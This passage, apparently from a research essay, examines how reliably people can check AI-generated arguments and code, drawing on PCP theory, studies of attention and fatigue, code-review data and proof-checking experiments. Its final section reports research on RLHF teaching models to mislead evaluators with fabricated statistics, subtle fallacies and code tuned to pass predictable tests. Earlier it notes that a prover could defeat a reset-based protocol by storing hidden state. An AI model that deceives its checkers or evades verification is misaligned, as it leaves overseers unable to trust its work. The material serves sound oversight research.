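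The result known as the PCP theorem (for probabilistically checkable proofs) followed in 1992 and reduced the reading to a fixed number of bits. Take the claim "statement T has a formal proof of at most m symbols", and let n be the length of T plus m. The theorem provides a checking program that runs in time polynomial in n, tosses a number of coins proportional to log n, and reads a number of bits of the written proof that stays the same however large n is. It guarantees that:

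- if the claim is true, there is a written proof that the program accepts with probability 1;
- if the claim is false, the program accepts any string whatever with probability at most 1/2.

Five independent runs reduce the second figure to 1/32, as in the matrix test. Before the program chooses which bits to read, the prover must translate its argument into a formal language and write out the full encoding, whose length is polynomial in n. A person who read those few bits would learn nothing about why the theorem is true.

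If the prover answers requests for bits one at a time, it can adjust later answers to fit earlier questions. Babai and colleagues suggest asking a separate copy of the prover one of the questions, chosen at random, and rejecting if the two answers differ. If the prover is an AI model, the verifier can restore it to a saved state before each question. Guan and colleagues' protocol relies on this, and its guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the verifier does not reset.

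### Why ordinary prose is different

In ordinary prose, an error in one sentence does not change the others. If one sentence in a 400-sentence argument contains a false premise, a reader who checks one sentence at random has a 1 in 400 chance of picking it.

Putting the text into an error-correcting code would protect it against copying errors but would not expose a false argument, which can be encoded just as validly as a true one. In a probabilistically checkable proof, the verifier also tests whether the encoded content obeys the rules of inference. This is possible because those rules are exact enough to write as equations, but no such equation exists for whether a source supports a claim. Someone could first translate the argument into a formal language, but would then have to check that the translation means the same as the original.

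Steps that rest on human judgment are harder to check. Guan and colleagues model such a judgment as an oracle, a box that returns answers but whose workings nobody can inspect. The classical theorems do not carry over to computations that consult arbitrary oracles, and some of these computations provably cannot be checked efficiently. Guan and colleagues therefore restrict their protocol to robust computations. Debate covers more cases, but it assumes that one of the two AI systems is truthful.

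### Following a suspicion without losing the guarantee

Most people check what catches their attention rather than a random sample. The organiser looks at Lee's sessions because Lee appears twice, and she may well find honest mistakes faster this way than by choosing entries at random. But a prover that can predict where she will look can leave the conflict somewhere else, so her method guarantees no more than letting the prover choose the entries.

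Zhang and colleagues show how she can use both methods. Before each round she sets a probability λ of drawing a requirement at random from the complete list. Otherwise she chooses a question based on the conversation so far. The prover sees the question but not how she chose it, so it cannot save its honest answers for the random draws. Even if her own questions never find anything, each round exposes a false claim with probability at least λ/J. In the matrix test, where she might sometimes choose the list r herself, that probability is at least λ/2.

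The number of rounds needed for 95% detection, with replacement and perfect checking, then works out as follows:

| Claim under review | Every check random | One check in five random, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requirements, one violated | 299 | 1,497 |
| 100 requirements, ten violated | 29 | 149 |
| Matrix product, Freivalds' test | 5 | 29 |

These figures don't count anything her own questions might catch, though any conflict those questions reveal still ends the review. To include the questions in the figures, she would need a separate argument for how often they expose a false claim, whatever the prover does.

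She can also weight the draw towards suspicious entries. Suppose she makes half her draws from ten requirements that worry her and half from the full list. Each draw then has a 5.5% chance of finding a conflict among the ten, so 53 draws find it with 95% probability. A conflict elsewhere has a 0.5% chance per draw and needs 598 draws for the same probability. Her guarantee for the whole schedule requires 598 draws, because she doesn't know in advance whether her suspicion is right.

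## What cognitive load, time and fatigue do to checking

An organiser who makes 299 random draws from a list of 100 requirements has a 95% chance of finding a single conflict, but only if she recognises it when she draws it. If she overlooks it 30% of the time, she needs 427 draws for the same chance. Checking every requirement once would be certain to find the conflict if she never overlooked it, but with this error rate she has a 30% chance of missing it. How often a person makes such mistakes depends partly on how much she must hold in mind at once, how long her attention lasts and how much time she has.

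### How much a reader can hold in mind

Working memory keeps information available while a person works with it, such as a digit carried in a sum. Nelson Cowan, in *The Magical Mystery Four*, estimates that young adults can hold three to five meaningful items at a time. George Miller's older and more famous estimate was seven, give or take two. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, the lower figure applies when people get little help from long-term memory or from grouping items together. Grouping makes a large difference. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four groups. The limit also varies with the material, from about eight digits to one or two pictures of shaded cubes. Psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limit, as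 *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains, so nobody can say exactly how many premises a reader can hold, but the number is certainly small compared with how many a long argument contains.

Relating items to each other is harder than storing them. Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) by asking people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. In a three-way interaction between treatment, age and sex, for example, a drug might work better in older patients than in younger ones, and that difference might be larger in women than in men. The researchers chose such problems because people have to consider all the variables together and cannot easily split the task into smaller ones. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on five-way interactions.

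Their confidence also fell, so they had some sense that the task was too hard for them. But the University of Queensland (2005) warned when it announced the results that an overloaded worker may switch to a simplified version of the task that leaves out part of the problem, especially under time pressure. A reader who does this with a step in an argument checks an easier statement than the one on the page and may approve the step without noticing the difference.

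Cognitive load is how much a person must read and hold in mind to carry out a check. A step's length is a poor guide to its cognitive load. To check the sentence "Since every session in S is admissible, condition (b) of Lemma 3 holds for Lee's panel," the organiser has to know which sessions belong to S, what "admissible" means, what condition (b) requires and when the panel takes place, and then relate all four. If the definitions are on pages 2, 9 and 17, she must also remember the ones she has found while she looks for the next. The sentence would be much easier to check if the definitions were printed beside it.

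Code reviewers face a similar problem when they read a colleague's changes to a program. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli's *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* reports an experiment in which 50 people, 46 of them professionals, looked for defects in three changes to a text editor. The researchers had planted most of the defects. Reviewers could find some by looking at a single place in the code, but had to combine information from several places to find others. For instance, one part of the code defined a command for moving a column, which took the old position and then the new one, but another part gave the command the new position first. Each part looks fine on its own, much like the two recolourings in Kempe's proof.

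Forty-five of the reviewers also took a working memory test, in which they remembered letters while doing sums. People with higher scores tended to find more of the defects that were spread across the code, with a modest rank correlation of 0.24 (0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings). For the other defects, the correlation was −0.01. Working memory therefore seems to matter mainly for finding defects that are spread across the code, and the time people spent reviewing predicted their results better.

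The size of the change mattered more. When a 31-line change contained a pair of swapped values like the one above, 76% of reviewers found it. In a 490-line change, they found defects of the same type 32% to 40% of the time. Baum and colleagues expected a larger drop among people with low memory scores but did not find one, so they could not tell whether the longer change overloaded the reviewers or led them to make less effort. Either explanation is a reason to give people less to read at once, but a reader needs to see both places to find the swapped values.

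The benefit of reordering the material is less clear. Baum and colleagues also tested orders that grouped related pieces of code against orders that scattered them. Twenty-six reviewers rated the scattered order as more complicated and 13 said the opposite, but there was no statistically significant difference in defects found per hour. The study had fewer participants than planned, so it may have missed a real benefit. In *Breaking the Alphabet*, a study by Rahman and Codabux, 66% of reviewers asked for a way to customise the order of files.

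### Attention when most steps are correct

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals towards the end of a shift. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small jumps, one per second, and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. In results published in 1948, they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments have found it.

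Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, so anyone whose attention lapsed at the wrong time could not go back to them. A person who monitors an AI agent as it works may have the same problem. A reader with a written argument can go back to a step, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that radiologists' images also stay on the screen until they choose to move on. But people still miss things in images that stay in front of them, and they miss more when there is rarely anything to find.

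People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1% in 2005, people missed 30% of the targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, skin lesions and road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in professionals too, including trained radiologists and airport security staff.

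The effect matters for AI arguments because most of their steps may be correct. Suppose a reader checks 1,000 steps and Wolfe's miss rates apply to her. If half the steps are false, she misses 7% of those and accepts 35 false steps. If a better AI system makes only ten errors, she misses 30% of them and accepts three. She is better off with the better system, but she is about four times as likely to miss each of its errors.

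A test full of planted errors can also make reviewers look more reliable than they are. In Baum and colleagues' study, reviewers had 22 defects to find in about 750 lines of code, and one said he or she rarely saw code that bad. People who find a third of the defects under those conditions may well find a smaller share when they expect the code to be fine.

The obvious remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to answer more slowly. The only one that increased the detection of rare targets was to insert short periods in which targets were common and tell people whether their answers were right. This also made people report more targets that were not there. The equivalent in a review of an argument would be to mix in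 batches of steps with known errors, which would probably lead the reader to reject more true claims.

Part of the explanation may be that people's minds wander when they seldom find anything. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. If its conclusion is right, a check that makes the reader do something at each step, such as writing down both session times before comparing them, might work better than one that only asks her to look for mistakes. That suggestion is an extrapolation, as is any application of these miss rates to arguments, because people in the experiments searched for an object in a picture, whereas someone checking an argument has to judge whether each statement follows.

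### Which effects of fatigue hold up

The popular theory of ego depletion implies that checking wears people out quickly. It holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so a person who has just used it on one task will do worse on the next. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, recall that their earlier analysis of published experiments found a medium-sized effect of d = 0.62, where d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Another team then corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects and got a result close to zero.

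Twenty-three laboratories ran the same ego-depletion experiment on a total of 2,141 people. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* reports an effect of d = 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). Dang (2016) objected in a commentary that the first task had not been tiring enough. In the original version, people got used to crossing out every "e" in a text and then had to resist the habit under more complicated rules. The replication kept the complicated rules but left out the stage that formed the habit.

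Later tests used other tasks. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories for *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) and found an effect of d = 0.06, which was not statistically significant. It was significant, at d = 0.08, only when they included participants whom their own rules excluded. The effect seemed larger in people who reported more fatigue. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020), run in 12 laboratories, did find a significant effect, but it was only d = 0.10, or 0.16 without participants who might have answered at random. Englert and Bertrams think the question is still open, as they argue in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (2021). But if the effect exists, it is probably much smaller than psychologists once believed, and it gives no good reason to expect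 a reader's tenth check to be worse than her first.

The best-known evidence of fatigue outside the laboratory is also in doubt. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) studied parole rulings by experienced Israeli judges and recorded the times of their two daily food breaks. The data covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges over 50 days, according to Columbia Business School (2011). Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to its earlier level after a break.

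Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that much of this pattern could arise without any fatigue. If favourable rulings take longer than unfavourable ones, a judge with ten minutes left who sees a long case coming may take the break early and hear the case afterwards. The last places in a session then go mostly to short cases, which tend to end in refusal. Glöckner simulated judges who planned this way and got a decline similar in size to the original, as Collins explains in *The "effect is too large" heuristic*. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued in Nautilus that the effect is too large for any psychological mechanism to have caused.

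People who favour automated decision aids in court have long cited the study as proof of human bias. Chatziathanasiou, in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, warns against this use of a doubtful result. Even if the study were sound, it would be weak evidence about checking, because it measured how often judges granted requests, and a judge who refuses more requests is not necessarily making more mistakes. A tired reviewer who rejects more arguments loses completeness by rejecting valid ones, but may accept no more invalid ones and so lose no soundness.

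The vigilance decrement is much better supported, but it describes long, monotonous watching. Baum and colleagues' study gives some idea of what happens in a more varied task. Its reviewers worked for a median of 84 minutes. They spent an average of 30 minutes on the first of the two long changes and 21 minutes on the second, and the number of defects they found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. They found slightly more defects per minute in the second review, so the total fell because they stopped sooner. The number of defects they found had little relation to how many hours they had already worked that day or how fit they said they felt. But 37 other people gave up during the long reviews, so these results describe those with the most stamina. Laboratory sessions are also far shorter than the years of work that exhausted the referees of the proof of the Kepler conjecture.

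### Reviewing twice as much code

The amount of work also limits how much time a person can spend on each check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that was trying to produce more code with AI. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

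By the end, developers who had been active for at least three months were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure in early 2025. The company had labelled about 90% of the new pull requests as AI-authored. Total volume had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median length of a pull request had also risen from 35 to 61 lines.

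| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had read the extra code as carefully as before, they would probably have found more to comment on, unless the code had improved. Still, an approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

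He and colleagues describe the merge rate, the share of pull requests that developers eventually merged, as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would have had to undo more of the new code if it had often broken the product in obvious ways.

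A high merge rate and a flat revert rate don't show that the reviews were still catching errors. A reviewer who approves everything also produces a high merge rate, so that rate is weak evidence once the reviewing itself has changed. Reverts record only the problems that someone noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change, so they miss security holes that nobody has found and code that will be hard to maintain next year. The revert rate could also have stayed flat because the human reviews had never caught much. To tell these possibilities apart, the company could have experts examine a random sample of silently approved changes in depth, or plant known defects and count how many reviewers find.

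This was one company, with generous AI budgets and many new projects, and other data on human review are mixed. Bodkin and colleagues measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed pull requests in public AI research code from 224 organisations. The rate stayed at about 80% for pull requests without signs of AI use and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among contributors they classed as operators of fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review.

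People may have to work harder to review AI-written code than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, but they found that AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, even after adjusting for size.

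None of these studies assigned reviewers a time limit, so they can't show how much accuracy a person loses when given half as long. In Baum and colleagues' experiment, where people could take as long as they liked, reviewers found about one more defect for each extra fifteen minutes they spent. Some of that difference is probably due to who takes longer. A conscientious reviewer might both spend more time and read more carefully, so cutting her review short by fifteen minutes would not necessarily make her miss one more defect.

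## What a checker's expertise changes

Two people can give an argument the same time and attention and reach different verdicts because one of them knows the subject better. Suppose a proof relies on the statement that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. A reader who tries 5, 13 and 17 finds nothing wrong and moves on. Someone who has worked with remainders knows that two numbers leaving remainder 3 multiply to give one that leaves remainder 1, so she tries 3 × 3 = 9 and, with no more work than the first reader, finds that the statement is false.

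An expert can also fill in reasoning that the writer left out, and is more likely to notice when an argument proves something other than its stated conclusion. Most of the direct evidence on these skills comes from studies of people judging short mathematical proofs, where researchers have a better chance of knowing the right verdict.

### Sound steps towards a different claim

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates who were taking a course on how to write proofs. The students judged four arguments for the same theorem: for any positive integer n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Earlier students had written all four in a take-home test, and Selden and Selden considered only one of them a proof. One of the other three, once tidied up, goes like this:

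1. Let n = 3m, where m is a positive integer.
2. Then n² = 9m² = 3(3m²).
3. So n² is a multiple of 3.

Every step is correct, but together they prove the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3, then n² is too. Replacing 3 with 4 shows why this is not enough. The same three steps prove that the square of any multiple of 4 is a multiple of 4, but the theorem fails for 4, because 2² is a multiple of 4 and 2 is not. A real proof therefore has to use something that is true of 3 and not of 4. The valid argument did this by showing that if n is not a multiple of 3, it has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and its square leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. The same method fails for 4 because the square of 4k + 2 is a multiple of 4.

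The version the students saw also had two smaller faults. It began by assuming that n² is a multiple of 3, as a proof of the theorem should, but then stated without justification that n = 3m and ended by concluding that m was a multiple of 3. A careful reader could have rejected it for either fault without noticing that it proved the converse. On first reading, four of the eight students accepted it, two were unsure and two rejected it. Only two students ever said that it proved the converse, and they were also the only two who had proved the theorem themselves at the start of the interview.

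Of the students' 32 first verdicts across all four arguments, 15 were right, eight were wrong and nine were "unsure". Selden and Selden remark that the students would probably have done about as well by chance. That is slightly harsh, since 15 of the 23 definite verdicts were right, but 23 verdicts are too few to rule out guessing.

By the end of a second reading, 26 of the 32 verdicts were right. The interviewer, who also taught the course, asked questions but did not reveal which arguments were valid. One student first took the converse argument for a proof. After several questions about it and half a minute of silence, she said it was not one. Nobody reread the arguments without an interviewer, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the questions and how much from rereading. Either way, the students had learned little new mathematics within the hour, so many of their early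 mistakes must have come from failing to use what they already knew.

The students said they went through a proof slowly, more than once, and made sure that each step followed. But they found mostly local errors and rarely commented on an argument's structure. In one of the invalid arguments, most of them spent a long time on a line with four mistakes, although nothing important in the argument depended on it. One student read this argument for 15 minutes and accepted it, apart from what he took to be a minor slip in notation.

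### How mathematicians read the same arguments

Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, showed the same four arguments and two others to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University. A camera in the screen tracked their eye movements. The number who accepted each argument as valid was:

| Argument | Mathematicians (of 12) | Students (of 18) |
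|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 3: confused cases, many errors | 0 | 9 |
| Multiples of 3: the argument Selden and Selden consider a proof | 7 | 11 |
| Multiples of 3: conclusion stated without support | 5 | 4 |
| Multiples of 3: the converse | 0 | 11 |
| The integral of 1/x | 6 | 11 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1, with one false step | 0 | 8 |

The false step in the last argument is the statement about remainders, to which 9 is a counterexample. Every mathematician rejected the three arguments that contained clear mistakes, while the students accepted them about half the time.

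The mathematicians did not take significantly longer over the six arguments, so extra time does not explain the gap. Both groups spent about six minutes looking at formulae, but this was 55% of the students' reading time and only 45% of the mathematicians'. The mathematicians spent more time on the words, which usually state how one line of a proof leads to the next. They also moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per argument, compared with 53 for the students, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. In the argument about primes, Inglis and Alcock counted how often a reader looked back at the previous line and then returned. Mathematicians did this much more at lines that needed an unstated justification than at other lines, and the difference was smaller for students. Someone working out the missing reasons would probably read this way, though an eye tracker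 can't record why a person looks at a line.

Experts may describe their own methods inaccurately. In an earlier study by Keith Weber, mathematicians said that they first skim a proof to get an overview. In the eye-tracking study, mathematicians spent on average half their reading time before they first looked at the last line. One said afterwards that she usually skims first, but her eye movements did not fit that description. These arguments were only a few lines long, and mathematicians might well skim a forty-page one. Still, anyone designing a review process for AI arguments would learn more from watching experts check them than from asking experts how they do it.

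Expertise may make checkers more likely to overlook a gap, as in the argument with an unsupported conclusion. That argument goes from n² = 3x to n × n = 3x, and then to the conclusion that 3 divides n. Mathematicians know that a prime number dividing a product must divide one of its factors, so they can fill in the missing step almost without noticing, while a student who does not know this sees a leap. Five of the 12 mathematicians accepted the argument, compared with four of the 18 students. The difference is not statistically significant, so this explanation is a guess, but it fits what Weber saw when he watched eight mathematicians at work. *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (Weber, 2008) reports that they used informal reasoning and examples as well as strict deduction. According to Inglis and Alcock, they sometimes bridged a gap in a way that clearly differed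 from what the argument's author had intended.

If an expert fills a gap in an AI system's argument, she may have a good reason to believe the claim, but she supplied part of that reason herself. She has learned less than she thinks about whether to trust the system's next argument, which may have a gap that nobody can fill.

### When experts disagree

Mathematicians split 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6 on the other three arguments. By Selden and Selden's verdicts on the four arguments about multiples of 3, the mathematicians were right 79% of the time and the students 57%. Inglis and Alcock chose not to publish such a score because they think the validity of two of the four arguments is disputable.

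Some mathematicians may have missed faults that others saw, and some seem to have applied a different standard. One said she bet the argument about 1/x worked, but that it was unclear how the writer defined the logarithm and the exponential function, and therefore what the proof was allowed to assume. Whether that is a fault depends on how much a writer may leave to the reader.

A larger study supports the second explanation. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians, who again disagreed substantially, to judge one short argument in undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. The researchers showed those who had accepted it a reason other mathematicians gave for rejecting it, but most did not change their minds. If they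 had merely overlooked a mistake, they would probably have changed their verdict.

In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they considered both unusual and knew colleagues might judge them differently. Experts therefore seem to agree well on ordinary arguments and clear mistakes, and to disagree about how much a writer may leave out.

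Execution reliability is therefore undefined until the person organising a review has settled what counts as carrying out a check correctly. If one expert passes a step because she can see how to justify it and another fails it because the justification is missing, neither has necessarily made a mistake. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, by Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), contains one possible rule. In their method for comparing AI models on mathematics, a critic can defeat an answer by showing that it leaves out or fails to explain something crucial, so that nobody can check it with reasonable effort. The prover is then responsible for filling gaps. This rule reduces completeness, because some correct answers will fail.

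A further problem in applying any of these results to AI arguments is that the theorems in Selden and Selden's and Inglis and Alcock's studies were all true. A mathematician who recognised a theorem knew it was true, which could have made her more forgiving of a gap in the proof. The studies measured how well people judge arguments, but no participant faced a persuasive argument for a false claim, which is the case that soundness concerns.

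### Errors that experts miss

Journal editors have tested their reviewers by planting errors. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to that number.

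Schroter and colleagues (2008) reported a similar test with three papers about randomised trials, each containing nine major and five minor errors. Before training, reviewers reported an average of about 2.6 of the nine major errors, or 29%. Some then attended a short course or worked through a self-teaching package. On the next paper, the trained groups found about three major errors and the untrained group found about two. Training helped a little, but trained reviewers still missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

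If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, together they would find 64% of the errors. The true figure is probably lower, because an error that is hard for one specialist to see is likely to be hard for the others.

These counts can understate how many errors reviewers noticed, because they include only the errors reviewers wrote about, and a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest. The counts are more worrying for papers with only one serious error, because a reviewer who misses it has nothing else to make her suspicious.

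Greiffenhagen (2023) describes publication in a peer-reviewed journal as often only the first step in mathematicians' acceptance of a result. In this account, acceptance comes later, as other mathematicians use the result and it holds up over time. A person deciding today whether to accept an AI system's new argument can't wait for others to test it this way.

Many errors got past both the writers and the reviewers of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems for testing AI systems. Both groups were mathematicians, and some of the problems take a specialist days to solve. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Nobody planted these errors, so the figure does not measure how often a reviewer misses one. An answer key is meant to make checking easy, but a checker who relies on a wrong one will confidently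 reject correct answers.

Grading AI-written proofs takes a lot of expert time. The step-by-step annotations in *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours of human work. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collected human verdicts on more than 5,000 proofs written by AI models. It found that models reached the right final answer more often than they produced a fully valid proof, so a grader who checks only the answer will pass many bad proofs. Researchers use human verdicts like these as the standard for judging AI checkers, although human graders presumably miss some errors too.

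Marro and colleagues expect that people will eventually be unable to grade whole solutions. They propose that experts rule only on specific alleged errors, such as whether a counterexample really refutes a lemma. If an expert correctly upholds an alleged error, the answer is wrong, but an answer with no upheld errors may still contain some that the critics missed. As in Leike's codebase example, the expert doesn't have to search for flaws, which is the task that reviewers in the planted-error trials seem to have done badly.

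### Whether relying on AI erodes the skill

If checking needs expertise, people who let AI do their work may gradually lose the ability to check it. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, develops this argument for university mathematics, starting from a distinction between bounded and unbounded checks. Substituting a proposed solution into an equation is a bounded check, because it takes little effort and does not require redoing the work. Judging whether a population is better modelled by exponential growth or by growth that levels off is an unbounded check, which substitution cannot settle. Osano argues that a student making an unbounded check needs roughly the competence required to do the work herself, and often more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

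The next premise is that people acquire this competence largely by doing the work themselves. A student who hands the work to an AI system too early never builds the competence, and a professional who does so later may get out of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the second danger in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Operators of an automated plant must take over when the system fails, but they have had little practice because it usually works. If both premises hold, AI most weakens people's ability to check in tasks where there is no easy way to check.

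One objection is that people said the same about calculators, and numeracy did not collapse. Osano replies that students learned the basics before they were given calculators, and that calculators did only the arithmetic, so students still had to set up the problem and explain the result. AI systems produce plausible output for every part of the task. Because of these differences, the calculator example does not settle the question, but the differences are not evidence that AI will turn out worse. Osano accepts that the premise about learning is uncertain, and leaves open whether students could build the same competence in other ways.

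Selden and Selden point out that checking a proof often means constructing smaller proofs along the way. Someone who spends her days checking AI arguments properly is still practising much of what an author does. A person who approves them without checking, as some of the code reviewers who approve changes without comment do, is more likely to lose those skills.

The claim that relying on AI erodes expertise has been argued much more often than it has been measured. Osano cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand secondary-school mathematics students. Students with unrestricted access to a tutor based on GPT-4 did better during practice than students who never had the tutor, but worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers did not have this effect. The experiment was short and its participants were still learning,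 so it is evidence that AI can stop people acquiring a skill, but only weak evidence about whether experts lose one. It also tested whether students could solve problems, not whether they could spot errors in someone else's solution, which is the skill a checker needs.

Selden and Selden's interviews offer a little evidence on the link between proving a theorem and checking a proof. The two students who recognised that one argument proved only the converse were the two who had proved the theorem themselves, but stronger students may simply be better at both. One of them also misread another argument, apparently because she saw in it a mistake she had made in her own first attempt. A proper test would assign people at random to work with or without AI for several months and then give everyone the same arguments, some with known errors, to check unaided.

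In the meantime, Osano proposes that students give AI only the work they can check themselves. This requires students to know what they can check, but Osano cites research in which people's confidence that they had understood technical material was only weakly related to how well they had understood it. One of Selden and Selden's students said of the converse argument that she could "see it better than the rest".

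## How presentation sways a checker short of time

An argument can be wrong and still be the easiest one to follow, as the converse argument was for that student. The person who wrote it was presumably not trying to fool anyone. But training can make AI systems good at writing such arguments, even if their developers want only correct answers.

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Suppose raters approve every correct answer and also a share m of the wrong ones. If a share a of the answers is correct, then:

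approval rate = a + (1 − a) × m

If a model answers 50% of the questions correctly (a = 0.5), and raters approve all of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones (m = 0.4), they approve 70% of its answers overall. If the model learns to answer 60% of the questions correctly, approval rises to 76%. If it gets no more questions right but learns to write wrong answers that fool raters 60% of the time, approval rises to 80%. Training on approval rewards both changes, but only the second is possible when the questions are too hard for the model.

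A checker's error rate can therefore change. Extra draws make up for the conflicts an organiser overlooks only if the share she overlooks stays the same, and a system trained on her approval might learn to make more of the mistakes she overlooks.

### People's errors before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens by having people judge answers that two small language models gave before and after RLHF. One model answered two-choice questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words) and argued for its answers. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, too little time to read the whole passage. The other model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct,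 and could run it on test cases they wrote. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and the other on chatbot users' general preferences. For the programs, they rewarded the model when its code passed two very simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

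| Task and reward | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In the first row, they were wrong more than half the time after training.

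The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes for the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

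Before training, the reading model's wrong arguments were often easy to reject. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After training, its arguments were more consistent, with subtler fallacies and more convincing invented evidence. In an answer about open-access journals, the model quoted economic statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so looking up the quotations would not have helped.

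When checking programs, evaluators often looked first for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators relied on running tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests but every test the evaluators wrote. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear layout made the error easy for evaluators to find. People tend to write similar simple tests, and a model can learn to pass a predictable test without solving the problem.

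### Whether ordinary training has this effect

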